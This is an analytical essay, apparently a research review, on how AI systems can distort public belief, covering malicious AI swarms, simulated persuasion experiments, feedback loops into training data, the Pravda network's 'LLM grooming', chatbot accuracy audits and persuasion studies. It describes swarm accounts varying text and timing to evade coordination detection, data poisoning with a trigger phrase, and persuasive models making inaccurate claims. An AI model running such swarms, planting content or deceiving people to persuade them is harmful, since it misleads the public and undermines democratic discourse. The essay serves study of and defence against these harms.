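*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, January 2026) is a widely discussed warning about accounts that look independent but are controlled by one operator. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt to responses as they come in, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

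The main danger the article describes is synthetic consensus, in which coordinated accounts create the appearance of wide agreement. Readers reasonably treat agreement among many separate people as evidence. Older networks of fake accounts were often detectable because they posted the same text at the same times. A language model can phrase one message in many ways and post it on irregular schedules, so the accounts look independent. Readers then overestimate how much evidence they have, and some repeat the message, adding real people to the apparent consensus.

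By Kish's formula, a thousand accounts under one operator count as a single judge, though they look like a thousand. If people accept an unfamiliar claim only after several contacts endorse it, most false claims won't spread far. A swarm could remove that protection by faking the missing endorsements. This explains why Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for coordination between accounts instead of judging whether each post is true.

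The article is a policy essay with no experiment of its own, and Schroeder and colleagues call the harms they describe "conditional claims" that may materialise. Their main historical example, the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, is evidence against such harms, since 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They reply that the operation also aimed to sow distrust, and that its scale, pace and ability to learn from results were limited by human labour, a constraint AI could remove.

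But the concentration of the audience suggests another limit, which cheaper text might not remove. Most people never saw much of the material, and attention was just as unevenly spread on Moltbook, where posts cost almost nothing to produce. In Yu and colleagues' simulation, raising the number of fabricators from one to five while keeping the number of honest agents the same increased acceptance among the honest agents only from 84.4% to 88.5%, so one source that everyone could find had already done most of the damage. Those honest agents were models with no other information on the subject, and people might respond differently to the number of fabricators.

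As of October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper about the risks for Africa, still describes swarms as a plausible near-future escalation whose full capabilities are "emerging rather than entrenched". It calls for researchers to define swarm-like behaviour by observable signs, such as persistence and the division of tasks between accounts. Without such a definition, investigators who find a coordinated network have no agreed way to tell a swarm from an older kind of operation that uses a language model to write its posts.

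### Eighty agents against two hundred simulated people

In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how coordinated agents could affect public opinion. They created 200 simulated people, each a language model with a profile based on a real Reddit user's past opinions. The simulated people discussed a topic for 50 rounds, either among themselves or with 80 added agents that always argued against the initial majority. Another model labelled every post as in favour, against or unclear. On three of the topics, the initial majority was in favour.

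| Topic | In favour at the end, without added agents | Against, without added agents | Against, with 80 added agents | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | 89.4% | 2.0% | 35.2% | +33.2 |
| Abortion | 84.5% | 7.5% | 20.0% | +12.5 |
| Feminism | 79.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% | +0.5 |

The paper's introduction gives a range of effects from 12.5 to 33.2 points, which excludes the result for feminism. On feminism, the added agents moved four points from support to the unclear category and almost none to opposition. On a fourth topic, Brexit, most of the simulated people began against, and the added agents argued in favour. The share in favour rose from 8.0% to 29.5%. Even without added agents, 81% ended with no clear view, so most of the initial opposition disappeared without their influence.

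He and colleagues explain the differences by the strength of consensus. They say support for capitalism was weak and therefore easy to overturn, support for abortion was moderate, and support for feminism was strong. But in their own figures, capitalism had the largest majority of the three at the end of the discussion without the added agents, and feminism had the smallest. Consensus at the start could have ranked differently, but the paper gives no separate measure of it, so the only evidence that a consensus was weak is that it was overturned.

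They also suggest, based on the Brexit result, that uncommitted people are especially open to persuasion. But feminism, which had by far the largest uncommitted share of the three topics in the table (20.5%), had the smallest rise in opposition.

The results may instead reflect the dispositions of the model that plays the people. A model keeps the dispositions it acquired in training whatever character it plays, and this model's training may have made it readier to criticise capitalism than feminism. The table would then rank topics by how readily the model criticises them, and would be weak evidence of how firmly a public holds its views. The paper doesn't test this, but someone could repeat the runs with models from several developers, and also start with a public opposed to capitalism and have the added agents defend it. If opinion on capitalism shifted easily in only one direction, or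 only with some models, the model's dispositions would be the likelier cause.

For abortion, the researchers also removed the 80 added agents partway through. Removing them at round 10 left opposition one point higher than with no added agents, and removing them at round 30 left it 5.5 points higher. The paper describes the second result as statistically equivalent to keeping the agents until the end, but in the main experiment doing so raised opposition by 12.5 points. Either less than half of the effect persisted after removal, or runs with similar settings can differ by about as much as the effect.

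Among 200 simulated people, adding 5 or 20 agents had no detectable effect. An effect appeared only with 40, which He and colleagues interpret as a critical mass. But in a group of 50, a single added agent raised opposition from 10.4% to 42.9% when everyone saw its posts. This 32.5-point rise was about as large as the effect of 80 agents among 200 people on views of capitalism, and far larger than their effect on views of abortion. In this simulation, visibility could therefore matter much more than the number of agents, and a platform's ranking system determines who sees which posts.

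### Are the simulated people a guide to real ones?

He and colleagues compared their simulated people with the Reddit users behind the profiles. The agents took up their assigned opinions fairly well, scoring 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.39 for a baseline. Their later changes of stance also resembled the users' histories more closely than a baseline's did. The profiles therefore carry some information about how those users posted in ordinary discussions. But the users never faced 80 coordinated opponents, so the comparison doesn't show how they would have responded to them.

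Checking that would require running the same discussion with real participants and with simulated versions of them, then comparing how far each group moved. None of the simulations described here does this. The closest evidence is that people in Centola's experiment and agents in the weather study both spread something further on clustered networks. But Centola studied behaviour rather than belief, and the agents had instructions to follow trusted peers.

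The artificial setting could make beliefs spread more or less easily than they would among real people. Simulated people can't close the app, ask a friend or read a newspaper, and they have no experience of their own to weigh against a stranger's argument, which probably makes them easier to persuade. But a model may also stick to what it learned in training where a person would give in out of embarrassment or loyalty. The simulations also record the stance of a post or a one-word answer, and a person who posts an opinion to fit in may not believe it.

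The choice of characters matters most. In the weather study, sceptical agents never adopted a claim, while credulous ones gave in to a single peer. A researcher could therefore produce almost any level of belief in a simulated town by changing the mix of characters. To predict what a real town would do, the researcher would first have to question its residents to find out how many resemble each kind.

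## What happens when models learn from text they have influenced?

When a resident posts an assistant's claim that the town's water is contaminated, she changes the text that later models will use. This creates a feedback loop in which model output changes public text and that text changes later model output. The loop has a fast route and a slow one.

Retrieval is the fast route. Once a search engine has indexed the post, an assistant can find it and repeat the claim, as agents did in Yu and colleagues' simulation. If the post and its copies disappear from the index, the assistant can no longer retrieve the claim.

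Training is the slow route. If the forum thread ends up in the next model's training text, that model may learn to associate the town with contaminated water, and deleting the post after that won't help. But one post among billions of pages will rarely have a noticeable effect, so this route matters most for claims that many pages repeat.

Theorists have mostly built mathematical models of the slow route, while audits of chatbots mostly test the fast one.

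### Learning by averaging

Many of the mathematical models build on DeGroot learning, which the statistician Morris DeGroot described in 1974. Everyone holds a numerical estimate, and in each round everyone replaces it with a weighted average of their own estimate and their neighbours'. If *p*(*t*) lists the estimates after *t* rounds, and each row of *T* holds the weights one person gives to everybody, then

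*p*(*t* + 1) = *T* *p*(*t*).

Suppose three residents estimate what share of the town's homes have brown water. A popular resident starts at 70% and the other two at 10%. In each round, she puts 80% of the weight on her own estimate and 10% on each of the others, while each of them splits the weight equally between their own estimate and hers. After one round, she is at 58% and they are at 40%. Eventually all three settle at 53%.

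If the residents' initial information was equally good, they should have settled at the simple average, 30%. The popular resident's first estimate makes up 71% of the final answer because the others absorb it and repeat it to her, and she treats what they say as new information. Unlike people in a cascade, who go wrong because they see only one another's choices, the residents see the estimates themselves and go wrong because they don't allow for repetition.

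Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson showed in 2010 that large populations can get very close to the truth by averaging their opinions, as long as nobody has too much influence. A chatbot that everyone consults could have that much influence.

### When do errors grow?

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, add an AI system to a network of this kind and track the size of people's errors. Their model has four main quantities:

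- Network amplification, *a*, is the factor by which resharing and ranking multiply an error as people pass it on.
- Verification, *d*, is the share of error that checking or forgetting removes in each round.
- Reliance on AI, *u*, is the share of people's information that comes from AI.
- Filtering, *k*, is the share of the AI's error that someone removes before it reaches people.

If *e* is the average error among people and *q* is the AI's error, then in the next round

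*e*<sub>next</sub> = *m e* + *b q*, where *m* = *a*(1 − *d*)(1 − *u*) and *b* = (1 − *d*)*u*(1 − *k*).

The AI retrains on a mixture of older data, with share *g*, and current public text:

*q*<sub>next</sub> = *g q* + (1 − *g*)*e*.

Errors die out if *m* + *b* is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. If the AI never retrained, its error would stay at *q* and people's error would settle at *bq*/(1 − *m*), provided *m* is below 1. Retraining on what people write would then make the AI worse only if people's error is larger than *q*, which happens when *m* + *b* is above 1.

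Suppose checking removes a fifth of all error in each round (*d* = 0.2), people get 30% of their information from AI (*u* = 0.3), and sharing multiplies errors by 1.5 (*a* = 1.5). Then *m* is 0.84 and, without filtering, *b* is 0.24. If the AI stayed fixed, people's error would settle at 1.5 times the AI's. If the AI is retrained, its error rises towards theirs, which raises theirs again. Filtering out a third of the AI's error lowers *b* to 0.16 and *m* + *b* to exactly 1, so errors shrink to zero only if the filter removes more than a third.

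The amount of current text in the training data affects only how fast errors grow. If current text makes up 10% of the data, errors in this example grow by 2.8% a round and double in about 25 rounds. If it makes up half, they double in about 13 rounds.

The condition also has an implication that is easy to miss. Without filtering, it simplifies to

*m* + *b* = (1 − *d*)[*a*(1 − *u*) + *u*].

The term in square brackets is an average of *a* and 1, weighted by how much people rely on one another and on AI. Because 1 − *d* is below 1, errors can grow only if *a* is above 1. But in that case, relying more on AI lowers the average. This is because the equations multiply errors by *a* when people pass them on, but don't amplify an error from the AI until people repeat it.

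| Reliance on AI | *m* | *b* without filtering | Sum | Filtering needed to stop growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.20 | 0.00 | 1.20 | No amount is enough |
| 20% | 0.96 | 0.16 | 1.12 | 75% |
| 30% | 0.84 | 0.24 | 1.08 | 33% |
| 40% | 0.72 | 0.32 | 1.04 | 12.5% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | None |

In this version of the model, AI can't destabilise a society that would be stable without it, meaning one where *a*(1 − *d*) is below 1. The sum is then a weighted average of *a*(1 − *d*) and 1 − *d*, both below 1, so errors die out without filtering. Bos and Bosi argue instead that greater reliance on AI requires more filtering in these societies. Their formula for the minimum filtering does rise with reliance there, but only from one negative number to another, and they treat negative results as zero.

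Their conclusion could still be right for reasons that this version leaves out. Later in the paper, Bos and Bosi assume that people verify less as AI use grows, though they offer no data on this. If reliance rose from 30% to 50% and verification fell from 20% to 10%, the sum would rise from 1.08 to 1.125 instead of falling to 1. AI could also raise *a*, since their definition of AI includes the recommender algorithms that help posts spread. And new models make mistakes of their own, which the equations don't include. With a steady supply of new mistakes, errors in a stable society would settle above zero, at a level that could rise with reliance on AI.

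The equations are also a linear approximation that holds only when beliefs are close to the truth. They can show whether small errors start to grow, but not whether that growth ends in collapse or levels off at a slightly wrong belief. The paper's appendix sketches a derivation from a rule in which people average their beliefs, and that rule has no amplification. With *a* = 1 and no filtering, the sum is 1 − *d*, so errors always shrink. Bos and Bosi add *a* as a separate assumption, and the possibility of runaway error depends on it. To test their theory, someone would have to measure whether people's errors grow on average as claims pass between them.

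### Whose evidence counts?

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also uses averaging but has no amplification, so errors can't grow without limit. The AI has no information of its own. In each round, it combines its previous output with a weighted average of people's current estimates, and people give its output some weight in their next estimate. Everyone eventually agrees, and the learning gap is the distance between this consensus and the simple average of everyone's initial evidence.

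Suppose a town has a majority group twice the size of its minority, and any two people are four times as likely to be connected if they belong to the same group. Without AI, the majority's evidence gets 75% of the weight in the final consensus, more than its fair share of 67%. If everyone relies on AI for 30% of each new estimate, the paper's formula gives the following weights. The fast AI keeps 10% of its previous output in each round, and the slow one keeps 90%.

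| Majority's weight in the AI's training | Majority's weight in the consensus, fast AI | Majority's weight in the consensus, slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 55% |
| 67% | 71% | 68% |
| 90% | 82% | 87% |

Both AIs bring the consensus closer to the fair 67% when the training weights match the population, and push it further away when the training data heavily overrepresent the majority. The slow AI preserves more of its first snapshot of opinion, taken before neighbours had influenced one another. This helps if the snapshot represents the town fairly, but it also magnifies the effect of badly chosen weights. With equal weights, the slow AI overcorrects and leaves the consensus further from 67% than it would be with no AI.

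A developer would rarely know how segregated a town is or how much each group uses AI, so Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether any choice of training weights improves learning across a range of towns. They prove that a range of such weights exists if the AI updates slowly enough, but that essentially none exist above a certain speed. This happens because a fast-updating AI trains on opinions it has just influenced.

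This standard is demanding because the weights have to work for every level of AI use in each group and across a very wide range of segregation. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, the range in the proof includes towns where connections within groups are more than 40 times as likely as those between groups. Acemoglu and colleagues note that their proof doesn't need bounds this wide. Even so, the theorem doesn't establish that fast updating is usually harmful, and the fast AI in the table improves on having no AI in two of the three rows.

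Giving the majority too much weight always worsens learning, and the damage increases with segregation. In a town where the majority is twice the size of the minority, any weight above 80% is too much. Favouring the minority helps only at intermediate levels of segregation, at least when people rely little on AI. In a well-mixed town it overcorrects, and in a highly segregated one the groups have too little contact to correct the AI's bias.

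The paper also compares one global AI with local AIs, each trained on people who know about a particular topic, such as parents for the school and plumbers for the water. The local AIs always improve learning compared with having no AI. Replacing them with a global one makes learning worse on at least one topic. But the model favours local AIs because it gives people who know nothing about a topic an estimate of zero instead of no estimate. A global AI that could recognise who had first-hand knowledge might do much better.

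### Evidence that returns to its source

People in this model receive evidence only once, at the start. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) show how a bad consensus could persist even if people steadily received new evidence. They use "lock-in" to mean that a belief becomes dominant and persists while the alternatives fade away.

In the paper's mathematical model, each user measures an unknown quantity in every round, with some random error. She combines her measurements with the AI's estimate by Bayes' rule, and the AI pools all the users' combined estimates. The AI discounts the certainty of each user's estimate by a factor λ<sub>1</sub>, and users discount the AI's certainty by λ<sub>2</sub>. Users mistakenly treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence. It already contains their earlier measurements, so they count those twice, and the AI then pools the double-counted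 evidence.

If there are *N* − 1 users, each trip around the loop multiplies the recycled evidence by

(*N* − 1)λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub>.

If this product is 1 or less, new measurements outweigh recycled evidence and everyone converges on the truth. If it is above 1, recycled evidence grows exponentially while new measurements add only a fixed amount per round, so the group becomes certain of a false value. With 100 users, this happens if both factors are above 0.1.

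However, that value may be only slightly wrong. It is an average of mostly early measurements, and the average of 100 independent measurements is typically about a tenth as far from the truth as a single one. An error shared by the early measurements, such as a misreported laboratory test, wouldn't average out. The group's certainty is a more serious problem than a slight error in the value, because it leaves the group unable to learn from later evidence.

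The result also requires the AI to treat its users as many separate sources. If it gave all users combined only the weight of one independent source, the product would equal λ<sub>2</sub>, which is below 1 if users discount the AI at all. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each individual tends to fall as groups grow, so their condition won't necessarily hold for a chatbot with a billion users.

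They also ran a simulation with 100 agents based on GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. The agents discussed four contested topics from Reddit, including whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, an "authority" running on the same model summarised everyone's beliefs, and the agents updated their own after consulting it. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. But the agents had no outside evidence, so the simulation didn't test whether such evidence could have changed their beliefs. The model's leanings might also explain which end the group converged on, as they might in He and colleagues' simulated debates.

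Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a log of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a public website. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If models train on what users write and then influence what users write next, variety should fall over time, and fall faster when a newly trained version arrives.

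On the main measure, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of the three version changes with usable data. The researchers then looked at the most active 1% of users to check whether individuals had changed. Among these users, variety fell after version changes on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall on the main measure wasn't one of them (*p* = 0.07).

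These data are weak evidence of a training loop. A new version may be better at certain tasks and attract more requests for them, which would reduce the variety of users' messages even if the model had never trained on them. Variety is also a poor proxy for belief, since someone can ask a chatbot about fewer topics without changing her mind about any of them. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and propose randomised experiments with real people.

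### Model collapse

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that language models deteriorate when each generation trains on text from the one before. This effect, which they called model collapse, is the best-known risk of training models on model-written text. Rare patterns disappear first, because a finite sample often misses them and the next generation then has no examples of them to learn from.

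A simple statistical example illustrates the effect. If someone takes 100 measurements from a bell curve, fits a new curve to them, draws 100 new measurements from that curve, and keeps repeating this, each fit underestimates the variance (a measure of spread) by 1% on average. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 37% of the original. A process like this would lose a true but unusual explanation of a water smell, such as extra chlorine while the utility cleans a main.

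In the same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that collapse depends on discarding the old data. If each generation's output is added to a collection that still includes the real data, the damage stays limited. In the bell-curve example, fitting each new curve to all the measurements so far keeps the expected variance above 98% of the original indefinitely.

Developers can keep their older text, so complete collapse looks avoidable. But keeping old data doesn't remove a false claim that has entered the collection, and a model could repeat such claims while still writing varied, fluent text. Bos and Bosi similarly suggest that the loop between AI and society could become unstable even if the AI systems themselves did not.

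### Planted pages or missing ones?

Some people try to exploit the feedback loop. The Pravda network, a group of about 370 websites, publishes pro-Kremlin articles in dozens of languages, mostly for machines, since hardly anyone reads them. Researchers call this tactic LLM grooming, but they disagree about how much it explains the false claims in chatbots' answers. Chatbots might repeat these claims because propagandists have flooded the web with them, or because no reliable source has written about the subject, a gap researchers call a data void.

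Much of the evidence for flooding comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein* reports NewsGuard's first audit of claims from the network, and Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA* reports a later one. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* describes a study of the network's German site by the German broadcaster NDR. The case for data voids comes from the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). NewsGuard also worked on NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which used false stories about current events.

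| Test | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda network claims, ten chatbots, March 2025 | Repeated in over 33% of cases | PCtipp |
| Five Pravda network claims, January 2026 | Repeated in half of cases | Pplware |
| 30 queries in NDR's study | Network cited in 2 | Centrum.cz |
| Poorly covered topics, 128 answers per model, October 2026 | Contested or false claims repeated in 70% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 71% (Mistral Large) | GDI |
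| 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian false stories, August 2026 | Chatbots debunked about three-quarters | NPR |

NewsGuard's Chine Labbé argues that chatbots favour whatever information is most widespread, so publishing a claim many times makes them more likely to repeat it. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and about six million in 2025, and the share of cases in which chatbots repeated its claims rose from a third to half. But the later share is based on only five claims, and a different five could have given a very different result.

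NDR's finding is evidence that volume is not the full explanation, since chatbots rarely cited the network even though the German site had published over 800,000 articles in three years. Citations may understate the network's influence, though, because it also spreads its material through Wikipedia. Citations can also overstate influence. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) covers a Reporters Without Borders finding about such content in chatbot answers, but GDI points out that citing a state outlet need not be a problem if the answer identifies the source and gives context.

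Chatbots did badly on topics that GDI had chosen for their thin coverage and much better on NPR's recent news stories, which fits the data-void explanation. In one of NPR's examples, Russia had shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery and Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. Every chatbot rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed it. Chatbots also did better than search engines overall, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. But the two tests used different questions and models, so coverage may not explain the whole difference.

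A test of Microsoft's Copilot comes closer to a fair comparison because it used the same claim in each language. Journalists asked about a false rumour that a Dane had died in an attack on a flying school in the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. Copilot answered correctly in English and French but confirmed the rumour in Finnish, Danish and Slovenian. Smaller languages have fewer fact-checks, which fits the data-void explanation. But models may also be less capable in those languages, and the test doesn't separate the two causes.

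Flooding is also more effective in a data void. Suppose 95 reliable pages cover a topic and someone adds five false ones. A search system that picked pages at random would choose a false page 5% of the time. On a topic with no reliable pages, the same five would supply every result. A propagandist would need 95 false pages to make up half the pages on the first topic. Real search systems rank pages instead of choosing at random, but a propagandist should still need fewer pages where reliable ones are missing. GDI also warns that adversaries can create voids by inventing a story that no newspaper has had reason to cover.

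Most of these tests probably measure the fast route, since they use recent stories and chatbots that can search the web. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, warns that the network's articles are also likely to flood training data. Centrum.cz cites research by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute as showing that 250 documents are enough to plant information in a model of any size. But the researchers trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and no ordinary text contradicted that pattern, whereas many accurate reports would contradict a false claim about a war. Auditors could check whether a claim had entered a model's parameters by repeating their questions with web search switched off.

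To distinguish flooding from data voids, researchers could ask chatbots about a planted claim before and after a reliable outlet first covers it. If the chatbots stop repeating the claim while the planted pages are still online, the lack of a good source was the main problem. If they keep repeating it, the more likely cause is the volume of planted pages or the model's own training.

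## Have the beliefs of real people been distorted?

A false answer can distort what a town believes only if an assistant gives it, residents see it, some of them change their minds, and the change lasts and spreads to their neighbours. Researchers have mostly studied these four steps separately. Those who audit a chatbot's answers don't learn who reads such answers, and those who pay people to talk to a chatbot don't learn how many would have done so unpaid.

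### How often are the answers wrong?

One of the largest audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (an association of public broadcasters) and the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own slant. They found at least one "significant issue" in 45% of the answers.

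Many of those issues would not leave a reader with a false belief. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, including correct answers that cited no source or the wrong one. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while no other assistant exceeded 24%. Journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20% of answers and a serious lack of context in 14%. Problems other than sourcing varied with the question. Journalists flagged them in 48% of the answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

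The method is an imperfect guide to ordinary use. Each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, which few people would do. The journalists were also judging how AI products treated their own employers' work, and those employers want regulators to act. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in its first audit to 37% in this one, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

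NewsGuard, the company behind one of the audits of the Pravda network, also measures how often chatbots repeat false claims that are already circulating. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports a rate of 35% in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of prompts that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Among the prompts they answered, the false share rose from 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase than the near doubling in the title. The share of all prompts in which chatbots correctly debunked the claim also rose, from 51% to 65%.

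NewsGuard tests each claim with three prompts, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). One is neutral, one assumes that the claim is true, and one imitates a malicious user trying to get around the model's safeguards. The overall rate of false responses therefore doesn't estimate how often an ordinary question gets a false answer. The rate also varies widely from month to month. NewsGuard (2025) reported that chatbots repeated false claims in 94 of 330 responses, or 28%, in June 2025. The rate fell to 20% in July, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), then rose to 35% in August. A new set of claims can easily cause swings like these. The January 2026 round used only ten claims, so a single claim that every chatbot repeated every time would have added ten points to the rate.

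Other organisations have tested newer models. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates chatbots, asked four of them more than 3,100 questions. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model. Kim and colleagues found that model judges tend to accept mistakes they would make themselves, so the grader could have missed some errors. It could also have marked correct answers wrong. NPR's test of 30 questions about foreign propaganda is useful because it included search engines. Abu-Fadel (2026) gives the counts in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*.

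| Test | What was tested | Type of failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU, May–June 2025 | 2,709 answers, four assistants | Significant accuracy problem | 20% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Ten chatbots | Repeated a false claim | 35% |
| NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), January | 11 chatbots, ten false claims | Repeated a false claim | Over 28% |
| The Straits Times, May 2026 | Election answers, four chatbots | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
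| Abu-Fadel, August 2026 | 180 answers, six chatbots | Did not challenge a false narrative | 7% |
| Abu-Fadel, August 2026 | 120 pages of search results | Relevant links gave only false information | 15% |

These rates measure different things, so they can't be averaged or read as a trend. The comparison within NPR's test is more informative because the chatbots and search engines were tested on the same false narratives, but the standards differed. A page of search results passed if one relevant link was sound, though a reader might have clicked on another.

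Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers more ordinary questions. The British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. No model repeated the main false claims behind the sensitive questions. The more common faults were presenting rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere and giving outdated figures. A resident who relies on last year's benefit rules, for example, has a false belief even though nobody tried to mislead her.

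Fact-checks seem to help models reject false claims, but not reliably. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93% of the false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the ones no such fact-checker had addressed. But the charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about fake images and false claims after it had published fact-checks of them.

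### Who sees the errors?

An error rate measures how many answers are wrong, but a population's belief depends on how many people receive the same wrong answer. Suppose a resident asks an assistant ten questions about the news, and 20% of its answers are inaccurate. If the errors are independent, she has an 89% chance of reading at least one inaccurate answer. But if her neighbours ask about other subjects, they will mostly read different errors. Many people in the town would then be wrong about something without sharing a false belief.

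A shared false belief is more likely when many people ask the same question and assistants tend to make the same mistake. Auditors can test whether assistants make the same mistake by asking several models the same question. To find out how many people ask that question, auditors need records of what people ask, which the companies hold.

Surveys can't show whether chatbots have distorted people's beliefs, because people can report only the errors they noticed, which are the least likely to have misled them. About half of US adults who get news from chatbots say they have come across information there that they believed to be inaccurate, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). Most readers may not check what they read, since only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of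 platforms*, 2026).

The summaries above search results reach more people than chatbots do, and they had the worst average in NPR's test, but products differed widely. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 queries and mostly debunked the claims, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed. Because far more people use Google, a typical searcher would probably have seen better answers than the average suggests. Google objected that the queries were rare and that many of the failed answers still contained useful context and links.

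In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations that used its models, two from Russia and the others from China, Iran and an Israeli company. It rated none of them above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (activity that stays within one community on one platform) to 6 (activity that provokes a policy response or violence). In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that had used Claude to run more than 100 fake political accounts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral. These interactions show that people had a chance to see the material, but they don't show whether it changed anyone's mind.

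Companies can report only the operations they detect, and they have some interest in describing those operations as failures. Wack and colleagues obtained better evidence from DCWeekly, a Russian-linked website that began using a language model to rewrite articles in September 2023. In a 2025 paper in *PNAS Nexus*, they reported that the site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and that survey participants found the articles about as persuasive and credible as before. The AI made articles easier to produce, but the paper doesn't show that it led more people to believe them.

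One story on DCWeekly did reach a wide audience. It falsely claimed that associates of Ukraine's president had bought two yachts with American aid, and US politicians repeated it while Congress was debating further aid. But the story had started with a video, and well-known people spread it, so it's not clear that the language model made much difference.

### Can a conversation change someone's mind?

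The evidence for the third link is much stronger because researchers can randomly assign some people to a neutral conversation, which lets them measure how much of a change in opinion comes from the persuasion.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published the largest of these experiments in *Science* in December 2025. Almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Additional training raised a model's persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and changing its instructions raised it by as much as 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with real or apparent facts and evidence.

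Making the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the researchers told a version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination of training and instructions shifted opinion by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and nearly 30% of the claims it produced were inaccurate.

The same month, in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues reported experiments on real election campaigns. A model argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or in the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. Among more than 2,300 Americans, a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In the Canadian and Polish experiments, with about 1,500 and 2,100 participants,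 the shifts were around 10 points. In all three countries, the models made inaccurate claims more often when arguing for the candidate on the right.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasive effects of models with those of people in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. They could choose the issues and research them in advance, and the best could win £1,000.

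| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with a neutral chat (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The models wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted a model to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. A correlation across 13 averages can't establish that the claims themselves persuaded people, since groups that make more claims may also differ in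 other ways.

Participants were poor at detecting errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether the participant thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). A reader who can't tell a false claim from a true one has no reason to discount it. The brown-water arithmetic made the same assumption about copied posts.

These experiments measured how participants rated policies and candidates, rather than whether they held false beliefs. A person can come to support a policy because a model told her something true. Both accurate and inaccurate claims may have moved participants, so a 14-point shift in opinion doesn't show how much their beliefs were distorted. The researchers also told the models to persuade, whereas the assistant that gave a resident the wrong answer about her water had no such instruction.

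### Conspiracy theories and ordinary questions

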